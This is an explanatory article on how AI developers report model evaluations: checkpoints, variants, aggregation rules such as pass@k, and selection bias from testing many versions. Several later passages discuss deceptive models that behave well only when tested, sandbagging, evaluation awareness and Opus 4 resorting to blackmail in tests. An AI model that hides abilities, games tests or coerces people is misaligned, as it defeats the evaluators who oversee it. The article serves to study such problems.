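# How AI developers report model evaluations: checkpoints tested, model variants and rules for combining results

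## What does a system card report, and what is a checkpoint?

In a system card, an AI developer reports its tests of a model at release. Some developers call it a model card or a model report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models, all publish them, and the documents have grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 runs to more than 200 pages. The early chapters give scores for coding, mathematics and web search. Later chapters cover how the model responds to harmful requests, whether it is honest, and whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report, by the count of the blogger Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

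Many results in a system card are reported as a score next to a model's name. Both are less definite than they look, because a developer may save and test many versions of a model before releasing one, and often has many scores to draw on when it reports a result. How much a reader can learn from the score depends on how much the developer discloses about these versions and scores.

### From two pages to two hundred

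The system card grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with every machine learning model they release. They worried that models made more errors for some groups of people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and in cases like hers the faults came to light only once the systems were in use. Buyers and users could learn from a model card what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups, such as those defined by age, sex or skin type. The two sample cards in the paper describe a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments.

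"Model Cards for Model Reporting" already covers much of this subject. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to state the model version so that users could match known faults to the right one. Their card for a toxicity classifier shows why this matters, since version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did better. They also asked developers to explain how they had calculated each figure, such as "average of 5 runs", and to include test data that outsiders could obtain. They admitted that a card depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and thought it unlikely that any standard would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or not.

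System cards began to include claims about catastrophic risk later, through company safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their models after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, and that new laws increasingly base reporting duties on those frameworks. A framework may set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company's policy calls for stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harms such as a model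 materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

To apply a rule like that, someone has to determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The developer publishes the finding and the tests behind it in the system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of tests for High biological capability and another for Critical. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe that leading companies now cite these results to support important claims about a model's level of risk. A carelessly reported figure might mislead a government about whether a model needs safeguards against weapons work, which is more serious than misleading the buyer of a smile detector.

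### Many models under one name

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The model first learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used methods in which people or AI systems judge the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. At any point during training, the developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint (Anthropic's word is snapshot), and run and test it like a finished model. Checkpoints from different weeks of the same training have different weights, so they are, strictly, different models.

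The line of checkpoints also splits into variants. One gets safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. For another, called the helpful-only variant, the developer omits or reverses that training. Developers need this variant because refusals hide what a model is able to do. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, which is good evidence about its refusal training but almost none about its skill. The helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would require. This second result is the relevant one for judging what someone could do with the model after getting past its refusals.

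Anthropic tested several safety-trained snapshots of Opus 4.6, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. Some did better on tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, others on tests of cyberattack or autonomous work, and Anthropic considered every snapshot's scores when assessing what the model could do. The published results are generally from the final snapshot, the one users get, but many of the dangerous-capability scores come from whichever snapshot did best. Other results combine several snapshots. To look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from a mixture of the final snapshot, a helpful-only one and two partly trained ones, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

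The developer then chooses one candidate to release, usually after some internal review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release; OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The released checkpoint may not be the most capable one. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, received an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

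A model variant is any version that differs from another of the same name in its training, safeguards or settings, though variants sometimes get their own names. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters, and an older Claude model answers the requests they block. The same article reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on rediscovering 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 "with safeguards disabled", a version that ordinary customers do not get.

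In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, one name covers a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller versions of each, and a router that picks among them. A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default ChatGPT model of 15 August with an update of 3 October. By OpenAI's measure, the work behind the update cut undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers another update that left the names unchanged. A score reported with a model name but no date may therefore describe a model that is no longer available.

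### From a task to a published number

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could coach a beginner through dangerous laboratory work. It has 100 questions, each describing a faulty lab protocol and asking for the fault. (The test and its scores are invented. The complications are real.)

The first thing to report about a test is its questions, including any changes made to them. FutureHouse, a research organisation, published a multiple-choice test called ProtocolQA. OpenAI made the questions open-ended when it tested its o3 model, so that the test would be harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but a reader who knows only the published version and misses the change will think the model performed worse than it did.

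Next the developer picks a checkpoint and puts a harness around it, which is the software that gives the model its tools, prompts and memory and sets its limits. Elicitation is the work of bringing out the model's best performance, for example through better prompts or more time to think. A low score can come from a poor model, a poor harness or safeguards that the developer forgot to switch off. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of these reports often can't tell which of these caused it. Developers can also make mistakes when describing test conditions. Six days after the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company corrected its description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (a token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes).

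The model attempts each question once or several times, and the attempts are graded by a human expert, by another model or against an answer key. The grading rules can change the score. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic first gave Opus 4.6 a score of 83.97%. A better method of detecting cheating then flagged three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the problems, which lowered the score to 83.73%. In a second set-up, with several agents working together, the company found eleven such answers. This time it blocked the leaked material and reran the problems. Eight of the eleven new answers were correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all eleven wrong, the score would have fallen by nearly 0.9 percentage points. Either rule is defensible, and outsiders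 can discuss the choice only because Anthropic reported it in the card's changelog.

A run is one pass of one checkpoint through all 100 questions. Say the model gets 61 right. Models choose their words with some randomness, so the developer repeats the run four times and gets 64, 58, 66 and 61. To report a single result, the developer needs an aggregation rule, which is a rule for combining the five scores into one. The mean is 62 and the maximum is 66. If a question counts as solved when any of the five attempts succeeded, a rule known as pass@5, the result is at least 66 and possibly much higher. If a question counts only when all five attempts succeeded, the result cannot exceed 58. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives a result of this stricter kind for one spreadsheet test, where Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five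 attempts, and a reader who took that figure for an ordinary average would underrate the model.

If the developer had set 65 beforehand as the threshold for alarm, the maximum would reach it and the mean would not, on the same answers. Real decisions are seldom so mechanical. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic weighs a portfolio of tests and treats the model as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, since its failures limit how far it can replace scarce experts. OpenAI cautiously treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology while conceding that it had no definitive evidence. Opus 4.6's benchmark scores had roughly reached the levels below which Anthropic had decided in advance that it could easily rule out a higher tier of AI research ability. Anthropic still ruled out that tier, mainly on the basis of qualitative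 impressions and a survey of its own staff.

Mowshowitz thinks most such decisions turn out well, but he reasonably asks what higher number on the Mythos 5.2 biology tests would have triggered the threshold. Some judgement is probably unavoidable at this step, but a developer can still state beforehand what result would change its mind.

### Repeating, checking and comparing

One reason people read these details is to repeat a result, which means running the same test on the same checkpoint and getting the same score within the stated error. A small mistake in the details can prevent this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 first listed "max effort" as the setting at which Fable did best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Two days later, the company corrected this to "high effort". Anyone who followed the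 first edition would presumably have got a lower score.

Readers can check the calculation behind a result without access to the model. In the BrowseComp correction, three answers moved the score by 0.24 points, which implies a test of about 1,250 questions. Readers can verify the subtraction by comparing that figure with the test's actual length, but they can't tell from this whether the model would give the same three answers on a second run.

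Scores from two developers are comparable only if both measured the same thing in the same way. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. According to IBTimes UK, Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model had done some of the answering. Those nine tasks are 7.4% of the test, so Fable's score on the full set could fall anywhere in a 7.4-point range. The two models also ran at different effort settings. Astra may well be better, and each score may be repeatable, but these differences make the 5.5-point lead less certain than it looks.

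Outsiders often can't repeat a result. The checkpoint may be a helpful-only variant or a copy from the middle of training, which the public never gets. The questions in a weapons test may also be private, sometimes because publishing them could help people who want to do harm. McCaslin and colleagues warn that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication when the model version, the harness or the test is private. A few outside groups get access by agreement, but everyone else has only the published document. In November 2026, OpenAI signed up four assessors who will see checkpoints and other internal material, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

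Mitchell and colleagues wanted test data to be public partly so that others could verify a model card. When the test is private, others can't check the results this way, and readers have to rely on the evidence in the report, which is not always enough. Mowshowitz often could not tell what the scores in the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon meant.

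## What happens when a developer tests many checkpoints and reports one result?

When outsiders can't rerun a test, the number of scores the developer had to choose from matters. The best of ten scores will usually beat a typical one, even if the ten checkpoints are equally good. If the developer also adjusts training in response to the scores, it may end up with a model that passes the tests without being any safer. Statisticians have dealt with versions of both problems for decades, and simple arithmetic shows how large the effects can be.

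### The best of several scores

The five runs of the invented lab-protocol test averaged 62, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores scatter) of about 3 points. Suppose the developer instead runs the test once on each of several checkpoints, all of which would average 62 over many runs. Any difference between a score and 62 is then due to chance, and the checkpoint with the highest score was probably lucky.

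If a developer tests two checkpoints and reports the higher score, that score equals the midpoint of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The midpoint is 62 on average, so the reported score exceeds 62 by half the average gap, on average. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the average gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13, standard deviations. Half of that is about 0.56 standard deviations, or about 1.7 points.

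For n checkpoints, let F(x) be the chance that a single score falls at or below x. The highest score falls at or below x only if all n scores do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. The expected excess is the area between these two curves, ∫(F(x) − F(x)ⁿ)dx. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so the area is positive whenever the scores vary at all, whether or not they follow a bell curve. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average excess is:

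| Checkpoints tested | Excess in standard deviations | Excess in points, independent scores | Excess in points, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

The first few checkpoints do most of the work. Going from ten to twenty adds only one more point.

The last column is included because the scores of checkpoints from the same training are rarely independent. One reason is that the checkpoints answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises every score. If the scores of any two checkpoints have correlation r, then all the checkpoints share a fraction r of each score's variance, and the remaining 1 − r is separate for each checkpoint. The shared part moves every score equally, so it can't help one checkpoint overtake another. Only the separate part creates an excess. Its standard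 deviation is √(1 − r) times that of the whole score, so the excess is multiplied by the same factor, which is 0.45 at a correlation of 0.8.

### Luck, real differences and the direction of the claim

So far we have assumed that the checkpoints are equally good, which is unrealistic. Suppose their true averages also vary around 62 with a standard deviation of 4 points, while luck still adds variation with a standard deviation of 3. Because variances add (16 + 9 = 25), the scores have a standard deviation of 5, and the best of ten independent checkpoints will score about 69.7 on average.

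True differences between checkpoints account for 16/25 of the variance in scores and, on average, the same share of the winner's lead. If the developer reruns the test on the winning checkpoint, it should expect a score of about 66.9, because the other 2.8 points were luck. But suppose the developer releases a different checkpoint, chosen for reasons unrelated to this test. That checkpoint would score 62 on average, so even 66.9 would overstate the expected performance of the model users get. Rerunning the test on the winner corrects for luck, but only testing the released checkpoint shows how well it performs.

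Whether reporting the highest score is misleading also depends on what the developer wants to claim. In an advertisement, the highest score flatters the model, because buyers will take it as the performance they can expect. But when the developer wants to rule out a dangerous ability, reporting the highest score is cautious. With the invented alarm threshold of 65 again, a model whose true average is 67 is over the line, but a single run has about a one in four chance of falling short and giving false reassurance. Ten independent checkpoints would all fall short about once in a million times. Testing ten also causes more false alarms: if the true average is only 62, at least one checkpoint will reach 65 about 82% of the time. A developer that reports its highest-scoring checkpoint on weapons tests, as Anthropic often does, therefore accepts more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

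Reporting the highest score doesn't protect against errors that affect every checkpoint. If a poor harness lowers every checkpoint's score by ten points, the highest score is also ten points too low, and testing another ten checkpoints won't help. On tests where a low score is good, such as how often a model agrees to a harmful request, the highest rate is the least favorable result, so a cautious developer reports that one.

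### The Llama 4 variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from pairwise contests. A model rated 50 points above another is expected to win about 57% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

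*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how developers used the site before releasing their models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The study drew on records of about 2 million votes and covered 243 public models from 42 developers. The published records leave out models in private testing, so the researchers also crawled the site from January to March 2025, collected 5,864 contests and asked the anonymous models who had trained them.

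Singh and colleagues used the answers to trace 64 private models to ten developers. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard and Amazon had 7. The researchers couldn't identify another 14 models. The method is a little unreliable because models may give the wrong maker, as some of LMArena's own experimental systems did when they named OpenAI or Google. The researchers also note that their three months coincided with Meta's launch, so other developers may have tested as heavily at other times.

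According to the abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 private variants then made one model public, which ranked second. The scores of the others remain private, so outsiders can't tell how much selection contributed to that ranking. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that the developer, Meta, had put a different version of Llama 4 on the Arena, one optimised for human preference. The published score therefore didn't describe the model that people could use.

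Singh and colleagues ran two small experiments to see what a developer gains from extra entries. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different checkpoints of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them.

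LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the gap between the identical copies to ordinary statistical noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. This is right, because if the published margins are read as 95% intervals, a gap of 17 points is only slightly more than one standard error. But a developer that can enter twice and keep the higher score benefits from that noise, which in this case made a difference of four places on the leaderboard.

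The larger dispute is over how much testing dozens of variants raises the best score. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 variants raised it by about 50 points. LMArena puts the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, which critiques an earlier version of the simulation that showed a 100-point gain, explains most of the difference. The simulated gain combines luck with the developer's success in finding a variant that really is better. The critique treats only the luck as bias, on the grounds that helping people find the best model is part of a benchmark's job.

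The two sides give similar estimates of how much luck alone raises the reported rating. Singh and colleagues calculate that a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard deviation (σ) of 6.34 points, and that choosing the best of 50 identical variants would add 17.7 points. Their formula, σ√(2 ln n), gives an upper limit that is rather loose for 50 variants. The exact figure is 2.25σ, or about 14 points, which is close to LMArena's 11.

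They also consider a case where the variants' true ratings differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With the exact multiplier, the best of 50 then leads by about 47 points. Roughly 43 of those points reflect a real difference and would remain no matter how many new votes were collected. The 20-point standard deviation is an assumption, though, and one pair of Cohere checkpoints isn't enough to confirm it.

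LMArena's position therefore holds for someone who only wants to know how good a listed model is, provided that the listed model is the one being sold. It is weaker when the rankings are treated as a contest between developers, because a company with 27 attempts can rank above a company that has better models but only one attempt. LMArena says that any developer may enter as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could enter models privately.

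LMArena also said in its first response that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison found this disappointing because a company can still test dozens of models and publish only the winner's score. As a partial remedy, LMArena's operators have since planned to label a developer's published score "provisional" if the developer tests more than ten models in parallel. The label will stay until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes, which retest the winner and so remove the luck involved in selecting it. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to, say, three private variants at a time.

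### Training until the tests pass

A developer can pick the best of ten checkpoints without changing any of them. During training, it can also see which tests a checkpoint fails, change the training and test again.

The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes the first detailed alignment assessment Anthropic published, which looks for harmful goals and habits in a model. Anthropic tested Opus 4 continually during the later stages of training. It reported that no snapshot showed significant signs of systematic deception or sandbagging (quoted in Gruber, 2025).

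The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubted that this process could catch a dangerous model. As nostalgebraist read the card, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots, used the results to guide training and stopped when the model passed enough of them. Any model released this way will pass most of the tests, because the developer would otherwise have gone on training. A safe model would pass, but so would a model that has learned to behave well only in the situations the tests contain, or a deceptive model that recognises tests and behaves well until its release. Nostalgebraist thought it unlikely that Opus 4 was deceptive, but said that little of this confidence came from the card, since a company that had mistakenly released a deceptive model might have published much the same document.

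Repeated testing can make a pass much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that a model is safe, and has a test that safe models always pass and unsafe models pass 20% of the time. If the model passes on the first attempt, the developer can raise its confidence to 95%. If the developer instead allows ten attempts, with retraining between them that changes the model's answers but doesn't fix any underlying fault, an unsafe model will pass at least once about 89% of the time, and a pass raises the developer's confidence only to 82%. Retraining may instead fix the fault and make the model safer, in which case the pass is correct, but the developer can't tell from the pass alone which has happened.

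Statisticians call a similar problem optional stopping. If no effect exists, a researcher who analyses an experiment once, at the usual 5% significance level, has a 5% chance of finding one anyway. If she checks after each of five equal batches of data and stops as soon as the result is significant, the chance rises to about 14%. With ten batches it is about 19%, and if she keeps collecting data and checking indefinitely, she is certain to get a false finding eventually. Researchers running clinical trials guard against this by fixing the number of analyses in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one.

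The researcher in this example can only get a better result by luck, whereas an AI developer can adjust the model to do better on the test. The developer's situation is most like that of machine learning researchers who keep reusing a test set while improving a system. If 100 programs guess at random on a test of 100 yes/no questions, each will average 50 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 5, but selecting the best program will give a score of about 62 or 63.

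Suppose the developer now uses the 100 total scores, without seeing the answer key, to combine the programs. It reverses all the answers of every program that scored below 50, then takes the majority vote of the 100 programs on each question. After the reversal, each program is right about 54% of the time. The majority is right far more often, so the combined system will score about 79. On a new set of questions it will score about 50, because it still contains no knowledge of the subject.

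Anthropic staff who had worked on the assessment replied to nostalgebraist, disputing the description more than the principle. They said they had mostly searched for inputs that made the model misbehave, adapting the search to each snapshot, and had relied much less on fixed sets of questions. They also had not targeted some faults directly. For example, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests, and since they didn't understand why, they took only general measures to improve its character. They thought training it on examples close to the test would have been an unacceptably narrow patch.

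One of them conceded that an adaptive search has the same problem, since a developer could keep training until its best search finds nothing. They also stressed that they had never offered the assessment as proof of safety. The main argument for releasing Opus 4 was that it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. I think this reply is adequate for Opus 4, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

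### Do the remedies work?

One remedy is a held-out test that the developer runs only after training ends. Singh and colleagues have some evidence that a separate test can expose narrow improvement. They trained versions of one model on mixtures containing different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed benchmark that resembles the Arena, while the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5% and 65.9%, respectively. Anyone who saw only the ArenaHard results would think the model had improved greatly. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to live votes. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the contrast between the two benchmarks.

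It is hard to keep a test held out, because if a model fails it, the developer will presumably fix the fault and run the test again, and the test has then guided the training. Anthropic's staff said that they had no test for Opus 4 that they deliberately ignored until the end. But they kept track of which tests had informed the training and gave more weight to the others. This is weaker than a true held-out test, and an outsider can't check it, but it takes little effort and avoids the worst of the bias from tests that guided the training.

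Outside testers have often had too little time, or a checkpoint other than the one released, to run the tests that the developer never sees. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, but didn't test the version that Anthropic released. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. Apollo found so many remarks about being tested in that model's outputs that it couldn't reach a formal assessment in the time available.

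Those remarks point to a harder problem, which is that a model may recognise a test it has never seen and behave better during it. New questions will show whether a model has merely learned the old ones, but they won't detect this behaviour.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offers one way around this. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with the model's awareness of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour then rose modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results hardly changed. So the ordinary scores were probably a little too favourable. But Anthropic also suggested that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case that suspicion would protect real users too. The method was also better at stopping the model from mentioning tests than at stopping it from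 recognising them. Like any other test, interpretability would lose its value if a developer trained a model until the internal signs looked good.

One of the Opus 4 staff also argued that a deceptive model would very probably have given itself away at some stage of its development, so clean results on early snapshots are some evidence against deception. This seems right to me, and it means that frequent testing can strengthen the evidence as well as weaken it, provided that the developer reports the early results. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for tests on which later checkpoints did much worse than earlier ones, since such a drop could indicate that the model had begun to hide its abilities. It found nothing worrying, but admitted that this check could easily miss subtle sandbagging if the model never mentioned what it was doing.

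After release, people use a model in situations that its developer didn't select. On Chatbot Arena, for example, a few thousand new votes on the quality of answers will correct a lucky rating. The record on safety is more mixed. OpenAI reported a large improvement from its October 2025 update to GPT-5, which suggests that the model still had many faults when it was released in August. Developers can correct faults like these while people use the model, but they can't rely on this method to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, because the first failure might be catastrophic.

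### What a reader needs to know

A reader can allow for much of this if the developer discloses a few facts about how it tested.

The number of checkpoints tested is the simplest detail to report. Suppose a model card gives a score of 66 on a test where repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3. If the developer tested one checkpoint, 66 is the best estimate of its ability. If 66 was the highest score among ten equally good and independent checkpoints, the best estimate is about 61.4. The count has to include checkpoints that the developer tested and abandoned, since reporting only the best result leaves them out. Singh and colleagues ask for a similar count on Chatbot Arena, including earlier submissions. They also propose limiting the number of variants, but that wouldn't suit safety tests, where developers should be free to test as many checkpoints as they can and the public benefits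 when they do.

A reader also needs to know the order of testing. If a model card gives only the last result, a model that passed a test at every snapshot looks identical to one that failed at five snapshots and passed at the sixth. The order also shows whether a test came after training ended, when the developer could no longer act on the result, and which snapshot an outside group received.

Finally, the developer should say which results changed the training. If it found a fault and left it alone, a later score on the same test is still good evidence, but if it trained the model on similar examples, the score is much weaker evidence of behaviour elsewhere. Developers would do well to write this down at the time. In the exchange about Opus 4, an Anthropic researcher first said that the company had not tried to reduce the model's habit of taking drastic action on its own initiative. He later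 corrected himself, saying that there had been some attempt, although he doubted that it had much effect.

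## How are many scores turned into one?

Even a reader who knows which checkpoints a developer tested, and in what order, can't interpret a published score without knowing how the developer calculated it. A dozen runs of a 100-question test produce 1,200 graded attempts, and the system card may report a single figure. The developer gets from one to the other in steps, and each step has its customary rules:

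| What the developer combines | Usual rule | What the result claims |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at one task | Mean, or pass@k | How often one attempt succeeds, or whether any of k attempts does |
| Tasks in a test | Mean | The share of such tasks the model can do |
| Runs of one checkpoint | Mean | The score to expect from another run |
| Checkpoints | The released one only, or the highest | What users get, or the most that any tested checkpoint achieved |
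| Variants | The highest | What the model could do if its refusals failed |
| Tests bearing on one threshold | Judgement by senior staff | Whether the model has reached the threshold |

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to choose the rule that fits their question, such as the mean for typical performance or a worst-case figure for risk. It also recommends writing down the rule used, because the choice affects what is being measured.

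### Twelve runs, four results

Suppose a developer tests two early checkpoints, A and B, and then the one it releases. Each gets four runs of a test on which the developer has set 50 as the threshold for alarm. (These scores are invented too.)

| Checkpoint | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 44 | 42 | 46 | 43 |
| B | 50 | 46 | 48 | 52 | 49 |
| Released | 47 | 49 | 45 | 51 | 48 |

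The released checkpoint has a mean of 48, and all twelve runs together have a mean of 46.7. The best checkpoint mean is 49, and the best single run is 52. Only the best single run crosses the threshold.

Someone who wants to know how the public model performs needs its own score, 48. The pooled mean of 46.7 doesn't describe any model, and it depends on how many weak checkpoints the developer tested. Testing a fourth checkpoint as weak as A would have lowered the mean to about 45.8 without changing the released model. Pooling makes more sense when a developer is looking for a rare fault, as Anthropic was when it searched transcripts from several snapshots for sandbagging.

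The 49 and the 52 are both attempts to estimate a ceiling. With four runs each, the checkpoint means have a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 1.3 points, so B's one-point lead over the released checkpoint could easily be luck. The 52 is even less reliable because it is the highest score from twelve single runs.

"The highest score" can refer to either of these figures. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports the highest score across all snapshots on each automated test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Applied to the table, that rule gives 49 if the developer averages each checkpoint's runs first, and 52 if it doesn't. Taking the best run of each checkpoint and then averaging those would give 49.7, because the order of the steps matters when one of them is a maximum.

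A threshold is only meaningful together with the rule for combining scores. On a multiple-choice virology test, Anthropic compared the model's mean score, 48.3%, with the human experts' average, 22.1%, so both figures were averages. On two longer virology tasks, it reported a "max of 5" instead. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on one and 0.9 on the other, against a threshold of 0.8. The best of five attempts is more likely to reach 0.8 than their mean, so readers need to know whether Anthropic set the threshold with the best of five in mind.

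### Thirty attempts at the same task

The best-known rule for combining attempts is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each.

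A developer could measure pass@k by making exactly k attempts at each task and checking whether any succeeded, but the result would vary a lot from one trial to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts, with n larger than k, and counted the c that succeeded. The estimate for the task is then

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With ten attempts, three successes and k = 5, there are 252 possible choices, 21 of which contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The developer then averages these estimates over all the tasks. It might seem simpler to take the observed failure rate of 70% and calculate 1 − 0.7⁵, which is 83%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. On average it comes out too low.

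If a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the chance of solving it rises quickly with the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts. Two developers could therefore correctly report 5% and 79% for the same model on the same task.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes every attempt is an independent draw from the same model. The assumption fails if the model can access files left over from an earlier attempt, or if the developer mixes attempts from different checkpoints.

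Even if attempts are independent, an average score alone is not enough to calculate pass@30. If a model scores 5% on a test because it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, its pass@30 is also 5%.

Real tests fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If every task had been equally hard for the agent, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent could solve some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

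Chen and colleagues also describe pass@k as the result of picking the best of k attempts using an oracle that already knows the right answer. A later version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. It solved 77.5% when the researchers used the official checks as the oracle, running them on a hundred attempts and keeping one that passed. When they instead kept the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, a gain about one-sixth as large.

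Pass@k is a fair measure of danger only if the attacker can quickly recognise a success. A hacker breaking into a server knows at once whether an attempt has worked and can easily try again, so a high k is realistic. Someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks before discovering the fault, so pass@30 would exaggerate how much the model helps.

Developers also need to report both k and n with the score. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that the estimate becomes very noisy when k is close to n, the total number of attempts. If k equals n, a single lucky success moves a task's score from 0 to 1. Developers may also change a model's settings to suit k. One small version of Codex did best with a single attempt at a low temperature (the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are), and with a hundred attempts at a much higher temperature.

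Taking the best score from several runs also hides unreliability. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can operate business software, Qwen and Opus both had a best score of 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task, but Qwen scored 0.10 on another run.

### How certain is the score?

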